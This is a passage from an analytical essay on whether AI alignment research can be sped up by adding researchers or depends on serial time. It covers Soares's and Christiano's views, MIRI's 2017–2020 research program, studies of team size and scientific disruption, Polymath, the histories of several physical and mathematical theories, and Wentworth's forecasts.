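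Christiano makes a similar point in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message for future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview in which he compares the present with a world that has twice as many AI researchers, half of whom care about the long term. He thinks that world sounds like a good trade, although its main drawback is "less time to think about the alignment problem per se".

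Asked on a podcast about speeding up all AI work by 20 percent, both safety and capabilities, Christiano replied that it doesn't matter much for alignment because everything would happen sooner. A LessWrong reader has cited this as a rejection of the claim that safety research is less parallel than capabilities research, but that overstates his remarks, which never mentioned serial or parallel work. His answer is hard to reconcile with the view that alignment needs much more serial time, since a general speed-up would then leave alignment well behind, but he gave no argument against that view.

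Christiano gave Wiblin and Harris a reason to welcome faster progress early on. If developers are already using most of the available computing power, later advances should come gradually. If investors wait until AI can clearly replace a lot of human labor, their money could produce a sudden burst of progress just when it is most dangerous. Here Christiano is concerned with how much time people will have once the problems are visible, while Soares cares about the total time before AGI because he expects the visible stage to be too short to use.

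One of Soares's readers thought the main thing to extend was the visible stage, the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and having a strong superintelligence. He thought each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another reader replied that this time is probably negative, because people may well build a superintelligence before they understand its basic shape, as they would if it emerged from a genetic algorithm.

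### Can alignment research begin before the systems exist?

Some critics doubt that there is a separate chain of alignment work to protect. One commenter compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which nobody can study separately from how to make fusion work. On this view, questions about how an AI will learn, or how it will extend a concept to new cases, are questions about capabilities. MIRI expects very capable systems to converge on the kind of mind its theory describes, however they started out. The commenter replied that researchers who can't predict what AI will look like in five years won't do better for ten, and that without experiments they have no way to catch their mistakes.

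Some evidence for this view comes from interpretability. Another commenter noted that researchers can't make sense of the features that a small, shallow network learns from handwritten digits, but can interpret most of those in a deep network trained on a large collection of photographs. The more capable network was easier to understand, and nobody could have found this out before that network existed.

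If the critics are right, slowing AI down is less useful than Soares supposed, because it also delays the systems that alignment researchers need to study. There still may not be enough time, because serial work that can't start until those systems exist has fewer years left before AGI than work that started in 2013. The critics' optimism therefore depends on that work not taking long. The commenter who made the fusion comparison expected alignment to be quite feasible if the AI community took it seriously in the last few years before AGI.

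### Would a craft be enough?

Another reader found Soares's argument persuasive only if success requires a comprehensive theory. Developers might instead have a craft of alignment, meaning methods that work on present systems without anyone fully knowing why. They could use AI systems aligned this way to help extend the craft to the next, more capable generation, and repeat the process as long as the craft stayed ahead of the systems' capabilities. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". It would replace one long chain of insights with many short steps that developers could check on real systems.

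Defenders of MIRI's position reply that they aren't asking for perfection. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept any method, understood or not, that let an AGI carry out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He didn't think existing techniques were on course to meet even that standard. The two sides can therefore agree that a craft would be good enough if it worked, but disagree about whether it would keep working as systems became more capable.

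Escape velocity also needs time between generations of AI. The reader who proposed it expected at least a few years to pass between an AI as clever as a village idiot and one as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer still before one far beyond him. Gaps that long would let developers test and repair their methods before relying on them again. If the same progress took a few weeks, they would be relying on methods tested only on much weaker systems.

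## Can more researchers make the theory arrive sooner?

Aligning AGI may take a theory. Soares argued in 2023 that putting more people to work on one mostly fails to produce it sooner, because alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack if a team with four times as many highly skilled people finishes in about a quarter of the time.

Instead, he saw each newcomer with the vision to lead research set off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's programs didn't help each other. John Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either of them, Adam Shimi's didn't speed up any of those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work didn't overlap with that of the other four.

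Leaders can still use help. Kosoy, for example, worked with Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI (2020) counted their work among its most interesting public research that year. Soares thought that partners like this, together with good operations staff, might make a leader about twice as fast. A second leader, however, adds almost nothing to the speed of the first.

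He blamed the size of the space of possible approaches. Few people have an intuition that suggests a plausible solution, most can't make progress without one, and two people's intuitions rarely agree. He considered this disagreement healthy, since fields often grow when later generations follow the founders whose ideas proved fruitful. He had also tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction. All of them failed, though he said someone else might succeed.

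Five leaders and a few failed experiments are weak evidence for a general rule. Soares's readers offered other explanations. One blamed the culture of the online forums where much of the field grew up, which reward people for inventing their own formalism, whereas academics have to build on earlier work to get published. Another pointed out that good theorists are seldom good managers, so their first attempts to coordinate a team will usually fail. If either reader is right, better institutions could help researchers combine their efforts, whereas Soares's explanation implies that they couldn't.

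His definition of stacking is also strict. As one reader said, nobody believes that a million people could build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, four times as many people would finish a 50-year project in 25 years, even though that doesn't count as stacking. The case against hiring therefore requires showing that additional leaders save hardly any time, which is a stronger claim than "researchers don't stack".

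### The shortest path

Soares supported this with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every leader's path succeeds after 30 years of study. The theory then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, no matter how many others join. He acknowledged that real paths differ in length, so more people would save some time, but not necessarily much.

The time saved by adding researchers depends on the length of the shortest path, because the theory arrives as soon as any one path succeeds. If path lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 40 years, the expected length of the shortest of *n* paths is 20 + 20 ÷ (*n* + 1) years. The table compares this assumption with others that also give a single path an average length of 30 years.

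| How long a path takes | 1 path | 4 paths | 10 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Evenly spread from 20 to 40 years | 30 | 24 | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| 20 years, plus an exponential wait averaging 10 | 30 | 22.5 | 21 | 20.1 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 60 years | 30 | 12 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Exponential, averaging 30 years | 30 | 7.5 | 3 | 0.3 |

"Exponential" means that an unfinished path is equally likely to succeed in the next month no matter how long it has already run. One of Soares's readers noticed that ten leaders on such paths would expect their first success in three years, the same as if their work stacked perfectly, even though none of them helps the others.

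The wait depends mainly on whether any path could be very short, rather than on whether leaders help each other, which is what Soares's evidence is about. A hundred leaders still need about 20 years or more in the first three rows, but only a few months in the last two, where a very short path is possible. Another reader made the same point in Soares's favor, arguing that more researchers can shorten the wait a great deal and still never get it below a minimum.

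The field's record doesn't rule out short paths. Suppose the five leaders Soares named had each worked for eight years by 2023. If path lengths were exponentially distributed with an average of 30 years, there would be a 26 percent chance that none had finished, so their lack of success would be unsurprising.

The toy model is too optimistic because it assumes that every path succeeds. One reader thought most directions fail, and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. Suppose one path in ten works, the working ones take between 20 and 40 years, and AGI is 25 years away. A single leader has a 2.5 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance that at least one leader finishes in time is 22 percent with ten leaders and 92 percent with a hundred. If AGI is 19 years away, the chance is zero for any number of leaders.

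These figures also assume that everyone starts on the same day. Someone who joins ten years late and needs at least 20 years can't finish before year 30. Late starters may need less time, though, because they can read what others have tried and avoid approaches that failed. Soares suspected that the workable paths might be visible only to people who had grown up learning from the partial successes of earlier failed attempts, in which case finding those paths would take a new generation.

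His remark about assistants matters more than he suggested. If good support doubles a leader's speed, a path of 20 to 40 years shrinks to 10 to 20. A single well-supported leader would then expect to finish in 15 years, sooner than the first of a hundred unsupported ones. On his own assumptions, MIRI could save a lot of time by spending money on support for the leaders it already had.

### MIRI's attempt to buy speed

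MIRI had already tried something close to this with its 2017 research directions, which *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) described only as "very preliminary and exploratory". Its senior staff had come to think AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought, and this changed their view of what research could produce results in time. MIRI began hiring software engineers to build and test ideas quickly, and Soares handed much of the management to Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, so that Soares could do more research.

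Soares expected less from MIRI's public research in 2017. He rated progress on each topic from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). He gave logical uncertainty, which he had grouped with the problem of how a system learns about a world that contains it, a 5 in both 2015 and 2016, but predicted a 2 for 2017.

The new program drew on separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun its forerunner around 2015. They were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, and for parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. They also wanted to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet implemented in code. They weren't trying to beat existing machine learning at practical tasks, and Soares wrote in 2018 that their algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon.

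Soares's main claim about speed in 2018 was that progress had become "more scalable in researcher hours". MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician whose research taste closely matched its own. Now it believed it could turn the work of excellent engineers from many backgrounds into progress, because the new research seemed to "give out its own guideposts". This claim was about adding people to a direction that leaders had already chosen, so it doesn't contradict what he wrote about leaders in 2023. Even in 2018 he thought that stating the alignment problem precisely was likely to be "a serial challenge", since some confusions can't clear up until others have.

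MIRI therefore tried to recruit people as capable as a high-end Google programmer, and didn't require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience. It helped run four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, and its retraining program let skilled programmers take time off work to learn. New staff had to move to Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI thought most exciting.

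At the same time, MIRI stopped sharing most of its results unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares expected this to speed up the work considerably, because researchers wouldn't have to polish half-formed ideas for outsiders or stop to ask whether each new thought might help somebody build AGI. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in private. He expected substantial drawbacks too. Recruiting and fundraising would be harder, and outside scientists would give less feedback. The policy also meant that only people MIRI could hire could take a piece of the problem and work on it in parallel.

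MIRI's spending rose quickly. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and $1.75 million in 2016, and planned to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million in 2017. By the end of 2020, it expected that year's total to be slightly above $7.4 million, more than four times the 2016 figure. These sums covered the whole institute, although the 2017 directions were its largest focus. The 2020 estimate exceeded MIRI's earlier forecast of $6.8 million mainly because of the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

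In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main effort. MIRI said this was partly because the work was slow relative to how soon AGI might come. Soares couldn't say whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was at fault. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to new experiments.

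MIRI quadrupled its budget and got no theory, but that doesn't prove that more money can't speed up the research. Outsiders can't check what the engineers produced, or whether ten of them produced more than five, and there was no smaller team doing the same work for comparison. The engineers may have made the research go much faster, but in a direction that led nowhere. The program also lasted less than four years as MIRI's main effort, so the lack of a theory by then doesn't show whether the path was wrong or was right but 20 years long.

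### What happens when a field grows

Studies of other sciences have far larger samples. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. They expected growth to entrench old ideas, because readers with too much to read fall back on the papers everyone knows, and new ideas that arrive too fast crowd each other out before any can spread.

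Citation data fit that prediction. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 percent received 1.5 percent of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7 percent. In larger fields, the list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. The correlation between successive years' rankings rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

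Chu and Evans also used a "disruption index", which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) ÷ (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers stopped citing the older work. A score near −1 means that they cite the paper as an addition to it.

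In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49 percent of papers scored above zero for disruption, compared with 13 percent in fields with 100,000. The share of papers in the top 5 percent for disruption fell even more steeply, from 8.8 percent to 0.6 percent.

Those are shares, however, and someone waiting for one breakthrough cares about the number of highly disruptive papers. In a field of 1,000 papers a year, 8.8 percent is 88 papers, while 0.6 percent of 100,000 is 600. A field a hundred times as large produces about seven times as many highly disruptive papers. The power law would give the same result with an exponent of about 0.4. This is a small increase for a hundredfold expansion, but the larger field still produces more new ideas. Its researchers may not have enough attention to recognize them.

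Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes. Their results are also weak evidence about a field with a handful of leaders. Foundational alignment theory is much too small to have the problems of a field with 100,000 new papers a year, and its number of researchers could double many times before it did.

### Small teams and large teams

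A related finding seems to favor Soares's solitary visionaries. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the same index to more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2019, covered 65 million. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Some of the effect arises because large teams take on different kinds of work, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for subject matter.

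Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that the index misleads because larger teams cite more references. With a longer list, a later paper is more likely to cite one of those references too, which lowers the score even if the work is just as original. Using 47 million publications, they randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Scores then rose with team size instead of falling. Large teams also scored higher on an alternative index they designed, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results.

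*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) had already reported that the original finding survives an adjustment for the number of references. Defenders of the finding replied to the new challenge within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), which shows that the alternative index is biased toward rating papers as disruptive. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, and most papers cite many obscure works. Of 511 papers that won Nobel Prizes, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the alternative.

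One of the 106 was a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, made from sodium atoms soon after another group had made one from rubidium. The original index scores the paper at −0.55 and the alternative at +0.61. The original score seems more accurate, since the sodium paper extended the earlier discovery rather than replacing it.

In 9.4 million articles, Lin and colleagues also found that multi-author teams wrote more of the papers in the bottom 5 percent for disruption than solo authors with equally long reference lists. This is good evidence that large teams do more work that extends earlier results. It doesn't show that they do less of the disruptive kind, because a group can have more than its share of both, as Nobel Prize winners do. The challengers' reversal isn't clean evidence either, because deleting references also changes other parts of the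 index, as Huang and Xie acknowledge.

Even if small teams are more disruptive, hiring more people could still help. A funder who can pay for 50 people could support 25 pairs working on different ideas instead of one team of 50. Soares described this arrangement, with each leader on a separate path. Whether it saves time again depends on how short the shortest path could be.

### How much does more effort buy?

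In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity declined sharply. For example, keeping up the regular doubling in the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

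That is mostly evidence about *φ*, the exponent on existing ideas in the growth economists' equation, rather than about whether researchers' efforts add up. Chip researchers may need more help each decade because the remaining problems are harder, even if they never get in each other's way. How much a larger team helps a project with a fixed goal depends on *λ*, the exponent on effort.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, averaged many published estimates of the return on research inputs and got about 0.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) takes this as a sign that research effort is hard to parallelize. The table shows how much larger a team would have to be to shorten a 50-year project, assuming the power law holds and there is no minimum time.

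| Exponent *λ* | To finish in 25 years | To finish in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times as many people | 3,125 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 25 times |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |

At 0.2, hiring is nearly hopeless for any field that already employs many people. A 32-fold increase would take a field of ten theorists to 320, who would be hard but not impossible to find. To finish in ten years, the field would need more than 31,000.

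The figure of 0.2 is shaky, though. Sequeira and Neves found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor certain results, and estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research by labor rather than other resources. Economists also have trouble measuring what research produces. They often count patents or use total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labor and capital don't account for. Neither measure would reflect a new concept of agency until long after someone thought of it.

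Recent models of AI research use the same exponent, usually with an assumed value rather than a measured one, such as the 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies the exponent to researchers and computing power combined. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such models neglect "generation time", the time one cycle of improvement takes. If that time can't shrink toward zero, progress can keep accelerating but can't become infinite by a finite date, however large each improvement is. Alignment theory may also have a minimum time, and an exponent estimated from whole economies can't show whether it does.

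### Mathematics by crowd

The closest thing to a direct test of adding people to theoretical work is Polymath, a series of open collaborations that the mathematician Timothy Gowers started in 2009. Gowers wanted to know whether many mathematicians could solve a problem together by posting small ideas in blog comments, instead of each working alone until they had something to publish.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a generalized game of tic-tac-toe. If the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of its squares, however small, must complete a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with tools from another branch of mathematics, and he wanted a more elementary proof. In 37 days, 27 people contributed about 800 comments and found one.

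This was fast, and it shows that at least some theoretical work can be divided. But the participants knew that the theorem was true, could state it exactly, and started with Gowers's plan for proving it. Researchers looking for a foundational theory of alignment have none of these advantages. The project also had only 27 contributors, so we can't infer from it what thousands could do.

A later Polymath project, begun in 2010, got stuck on a question Paul Erdős had asked in the 1930s about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. He asked whether, in every such sequence, you can reach a total as far from zero as you like by choosing a step size, such as every third term, and adding up the terms you land on until some stopping point. The group made partial progress, including reducing the question to a more structured one, but couldn't finish. Terence Tao proved in 2015 that the answer is yes, using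 that reduction and work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł that hadn't existed when the group was stuck. With more participants in 2010, the group might have found the missing idea itself instead of having to wait for it.

The project on prime numbers shows both kinds of progress. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Within months, a Polymath group had improved each part of his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that reduced it to 600. In a second round of the project, the group combined his ideas with its own and reached 246. The group was very good at improving a method once somebody had found it, but alignment theory has not yet reached that stage.

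## How long have comparable theories taken?

Soares drew his idea of research that takes 25 years from the history of mathematics and physics, where he saw two kinds of delay. One is the time a single person needs. He thought it was hard to get something like Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry unless somebody retreats "to a mountain lair for a handful of years" to rebuild the concepts.

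The other is the time a field needs to train a new generation of researchers, who have to learn the field's subtly bad concepts before they can replace them. Soares quoted the physicist Max Planck, who said that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it.

A field with 15 years left has time for a five-year retreat, but perhaps not for a generational change. Soares imagined three rounds of replacement for alignment, which would take 75 years at 25 years each. To fit into the 25 years of his toy model, each round would have to take a little over eight years, about as long as a doctorate and a first research job.

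### Five theories with dates

Soares gave no dates for his examples. Besides general relativity and algebraic geometry, he mentioned quantum physics and metamathematics (the mathematical study of proof). In 2018 he had used Faraday and Maxwell as examples. The table separates the last stretch of work on five such theories from the earlier work it relied on.

| Theory | Last stretch | Earlier work |
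|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic field | Maxwell, 1855 to 1865 | Faraday's research on induction, from 1831 |
| General relativity | Einstein, 1907 to 1915 | Geometry of curved spaces, from 1854 |
| Modern algebraic geometry | Grothendieck and collaborators, about 1956 to 1970 | Repairs to the subject's foundations, from the 1930s |
| Quantum mechanics | Heisenberg, Schrödinger and others, 1925 to 1927 | Planck's idea of the quantum, 1900 |
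| Computability | Turing, 1935 to 1936 | Hilbert's question of 1928; modern logic, from 1879 |

The last stretch, done by the person who finished the theory, took between one and about 14 years. The whole process, counted from the earliest date in each row, took between 27 and 61 years. "Decades" therefore fairly describes the whole process but not the last stretch.

Faraday and Maxwell fit the generational story well. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, the year Maxwell was born. Maxwell later wrote that he had resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read Faraday's own researches, so he did grow up on a half-formed framework and then replace it. But Faraday knew little mathematics, and few mathematicians took his lines of force seriously. Some of the 24 years before Maxwell's first paper on the subject may have passed because no mathematician was willing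 to work on Faraday's ideas. The "three lines" that Soares credits to Maxwell date from the 1880s, when Oliver Heaviside condensed the twenty equations in Maxwell's 1865 paper.

Einstein fits less well. He overturned the accepted view of space and time at 26 and Newton's theory of gravity at 36, so nobody had to wait for a new generation between the two. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall feels no weight. Turning this into a theory took eight years, partly because he had to learn the geometry of curved spaces, which his friend Marcel Grossmann found for him in 1912. Mathematicians had spent half a century developing it for their own reasons. Einstein also mistakenly rejected nearly correct equations in 1912 and worked on a wrong theory for more than two years. After he lectured on the problem in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert took it up and arrived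 at closely related equations that November, almost at the same time as Einstein, so a second person could evidently go very fast once somebody had framed the problem.

Algebraic geometry is the best example of a field whose foundations were repeatedly replaced. An Italian school led the subject from the late nineteenth century, but its reliance on geometric intuition left gaps in its proofs. Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt the field on modern algebra in the 1930s and 1940s, and Grothendieck replaced their foundations from the late 1950s, so it went through three frameworks in roughly 70 years. Proving Weil's conjectures of 1949 was one of the main goals of the rebuilding, and Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne proved the last of them about 25 years later. Grothendieck, however, had trained in a different branch of mathematics and came to algebraic geometry in his late twenties.

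Alan Turing's work is the most encouraging example for anyone hoping for quick deconfusion. In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of a basic logical system is valid. Proving that no such procedure exists required an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, and until then people had only an intuitive idea. Turing heard about the question in lectures in 1935 and had his definition and his answer by the following spring. Alonzo Church had independently reached the same answer by a different method.

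Computability theory took eight years counting from Hilbert's question, or 57 counting from Gottlob Frege's logic of 1879. Both figures are defensible, and which kind applies to alignment depends on how much of the preparation already exists. Probability theory, decision theory and the theory of machine learning may already provide the mathematics alignment needs, as the geometry that Grossmann found in the library did for general relativity. Or alignment may need mathematics that nobody has started to develop.

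The time these theories took is only an upper limit on the time they needed, because a few people in no particular hurry did most of the early work. But the table includes only theories that succeeded, so it understates how long such work usually takes. A fair sample would also include the centuries of work on causality and the theories that researchers sought and never found.

### Can confusion end suddenly?

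In the discussion under MIRI's 2024 update, one reader used the same history to argue for optimism. They thought the field could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. They estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried to develop original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so they considered those people's failure weak evidence that the problem is too hard for us to solve.

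The reader's main example was the ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light waves. Physicists spent decades looking for it because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but neither gave up absolute rest, even after Einstein published a theory without it. The reader argued that progress can look impossible when a whole field shares a wrong concept, and worried that MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own concepts for the difficulty of the subject.

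Soares could also cite the ether, since two established physicists kept the old framework and a 26-year-old replaced it. He and the reader disagree about what would have helped. In Soares's view, a field has to wait for people who have absorbed the old ideas without becoming attached to them. The reader proposed having more people work from different starting assumptions, which a funder can begin to arrange at once.

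The reader also pointed out that conceptual progress often looks sudden, because most of the world sees only somebody "doing some weird thing over there" until a finished work makes it clear. The reader's examples were Newton's "year of wonders", Einstein's papers of 1905 and Darwin's *Origin of Species*. These are better evidence that outsiders can't see progress coming than that progress is quick. Newton's "year of wonders" began in 1665, but he didn't publish the *Principia* until 1687. Darwin had the idea of natural selection in 1838 and spent about eight of the next 21 years on barnacles before publishing it in 1859, so an observer in 1858 would have seen little sign of the theory.

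So the lack of a visible breakthrough at MIRI is weak evidence of how close one is. It also gives no reason to expect one within ten years, and the reader did not estimate how likely that was.

### Do fields wait for funerals?

Economists have tested Planck's remark on a much larger sample. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had worked, then compared these with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

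After a star scientist died, former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while outsiders, who had not collaborated with the star, published 8.6 percent more. The gap grew over time, and after five years the outsiders' extra papers fully made up for the collaborators' missing ones. Judged by citations, the additional work was unusually good. The number of outsiders' papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

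Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Few of the stars could have kept rivals out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 had sat on the main government panels that review grant applications in the five years before they died, and another three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, and close-knit groups of surviving collaborators appeared able to discourage newcomers still.

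This supports Planck's view that established researchers can hold a field back, but it counts against the generational part of Soares's argument. The scientists who moved in were mostly experienced researchers from other subfields. Neither students raised in the old framework nor the star's direct competitors drove the change. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different and more recent literature. If alignment theory works the same way, it could get new concepts by attracting established mathematicians or physicists, without spending 20 years training a new generation.

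There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. Azoulay and colleagues studied ordinary progress within a settled science, and the newcomers' papers didn't radically overturn earlier work, as measured by the disruption index. They also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Alignment theory resembles pure mathematics more than biomedicine. Azoulay and colleagues also report that earlier studies of scientific revolutions found little support for the idea that established scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices. But those studies concern how fast people accept a new idea once it exists, and alignment theorists don't yet have the idea they need.

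### How long did conjectures stay open?

Pure mathematics has a rough record. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed the conjectures it could find on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020, before AI systems began to settle famous open problems. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share of conjectures still open after a given number of years closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

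On that curve, the chance that mathematicians resolve a conjecture within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/117).

That comes to about 6 percent in ten years, 14 percent in 25 and 26 percent in 50. A theory that needed two independent results of this kind would have about a 2 percent chance of getting both within 25 years.

These odds are much worse than Soares's, but the list is not a fair sample. Wikipedia's editors remember conjectures partly because they were hard, which makes the typical wait look longer. Bergal notes that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the wait look shorter. She also notes that there are few data points for the longest waits. Alignment theory differs from these conjectures because they are already precise statements. Turing's problem became tractable only when he found the right definition, and the list leaves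 out the time mathematicians spent looking for definitions.

The exponential shape doesn't rule out a minimum length for research. If each conjecture needed its own fixed number of years, whatever anyone did, and most of these times were short but a few were very long, the combined record could follow exactly the same curve. The curve describes the whole collection of problems, so it can't show whether twice as many mathematicians would have solved any one of them sooner.

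### Counting labor instead of years

Another way to compare problems is by how much work they take. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. Its five labels, from easiest to hardest, are trivial, steam engine, Apollo program, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

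In 2026 *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long post on the scale, attached rough numbers of person-years to the labels:

| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 1700 to 1900 |
| Apollo, with the rocketry before it | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | 1971 to 2026 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

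These figures are loose, and most came from language models. For AI safety work, the post's author asked Claude and ChatGPT for several estimates and kept the lowest and highest overall. ChatGPT's estimates were consistently higher. The total also covers all safety work, of which foundational theory is only a small part.

By this count, alignment has received about as much labor as steam-engine safety had by some point between 1870 and 1900, when engineers had at least the outline of a solution. Rocketry reached the same amount between 1945 and 1954, when rockets could fly about 200 miles and a Moon landing seemed generations away. The author judged alignment harder than steam-engine safety, probably easier than Apollo, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent done.

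The breakdown of the totals is more relevant to serial time. Thermodynamics, the theory behind steam power, took an estimated 500 to 1,200 person-years between 1820 and 1880. That is about 4 percent of the labor, spread over 60 of the 200 years. Early rocket theory and experiment took 250 to 350 person-years between 1903 and 1945, about a hundredth of 1 percent of the labor but well over half of the time. In both cases the ideas took many years but very little of the labor, as Soares would expect. But those totals work out to only about six to eight people at a time on early rocketry and eight to twenty on thermodynamics, so neglect could also explain the slow pace. The figures can't show how quickly either theory would have been developed if a government had made it a high priority.

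P versus NP is the hardest class on Olah's scale that anyone might still solve, yet it has taken about a thousandth of the labor of Apollo. The author guesses, "very arbitrarily", that the eventual total will be between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years, which is still closer to the figure for steam-engine safety than to Apollo's. The scale therefore measures roughly how much work a problem needs up to Apollo, and beyond that how far the problem depends on an insight that few people are able or motivated to look for. The United States could hire hundreds of thousands of people to reach the Moon because most of them could do useful work on a part of the job, but nobody knows how to divide up the search for a missing idea in that way.

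Putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP means believing that most current safety work won't carry over to AI far smarter than people, and that success requires an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. The author associates this view with MIRI but doubts it. Most industries become safe by adding one precaution after another, and the author expects alignment to be more like air safety than cryptography, but allows that an essential piece of theory may be missing, as aerodynamics once was for aircraft.

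Counting person-years can't show which of these views is right. If MIRI is right, much of the labor in the last row of the table brought the theory no closer, and "10 to 20 percent done" has no clear meaning, because a field can finish nearly all the work it knows how to do and still lack the idea it needs.

### What the theorists expect

John Wentworth has published the most explicit forecasts of anyone working on the theory. In *The Plan* (2021), he gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, although he expected AGI in about 10 to 15 years. He thought researchers studying agency would need about five years to go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. He expected to go faster than MIRI because he was studying agents in general, including bacteria and markets, instead of trying to design an AI with provable properties.

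A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), he revealed that he had privately estimated eight years in all, three for the core concepts and five for making them work in practice. He believed he was on schedule, with seven years left. He also thought his training program saved newcomers at least three years by getting them past the bad ideas everyone starts with. If so, good teaching can speed up at least some of the preparation that Soares leaves to the next generation.

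The forecast didn't hold up. By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared set of questions and methods, and he put the chance of a good outcome definitely below half. He and his colleague David Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor from their theory and learned very little. They estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth's longer scenario for AGI at the time was about ten years. If "on track" meant finishing by then, the remaining work would have taken them 30 to 40 years at their existing pace, which is much closer to Soares's view than to the original eight years.

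He thought such a speed-up was possible because he believed working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his productivity. That is more than the doubling Soares expected from good support, though it is one researcher's judgment of his own output.

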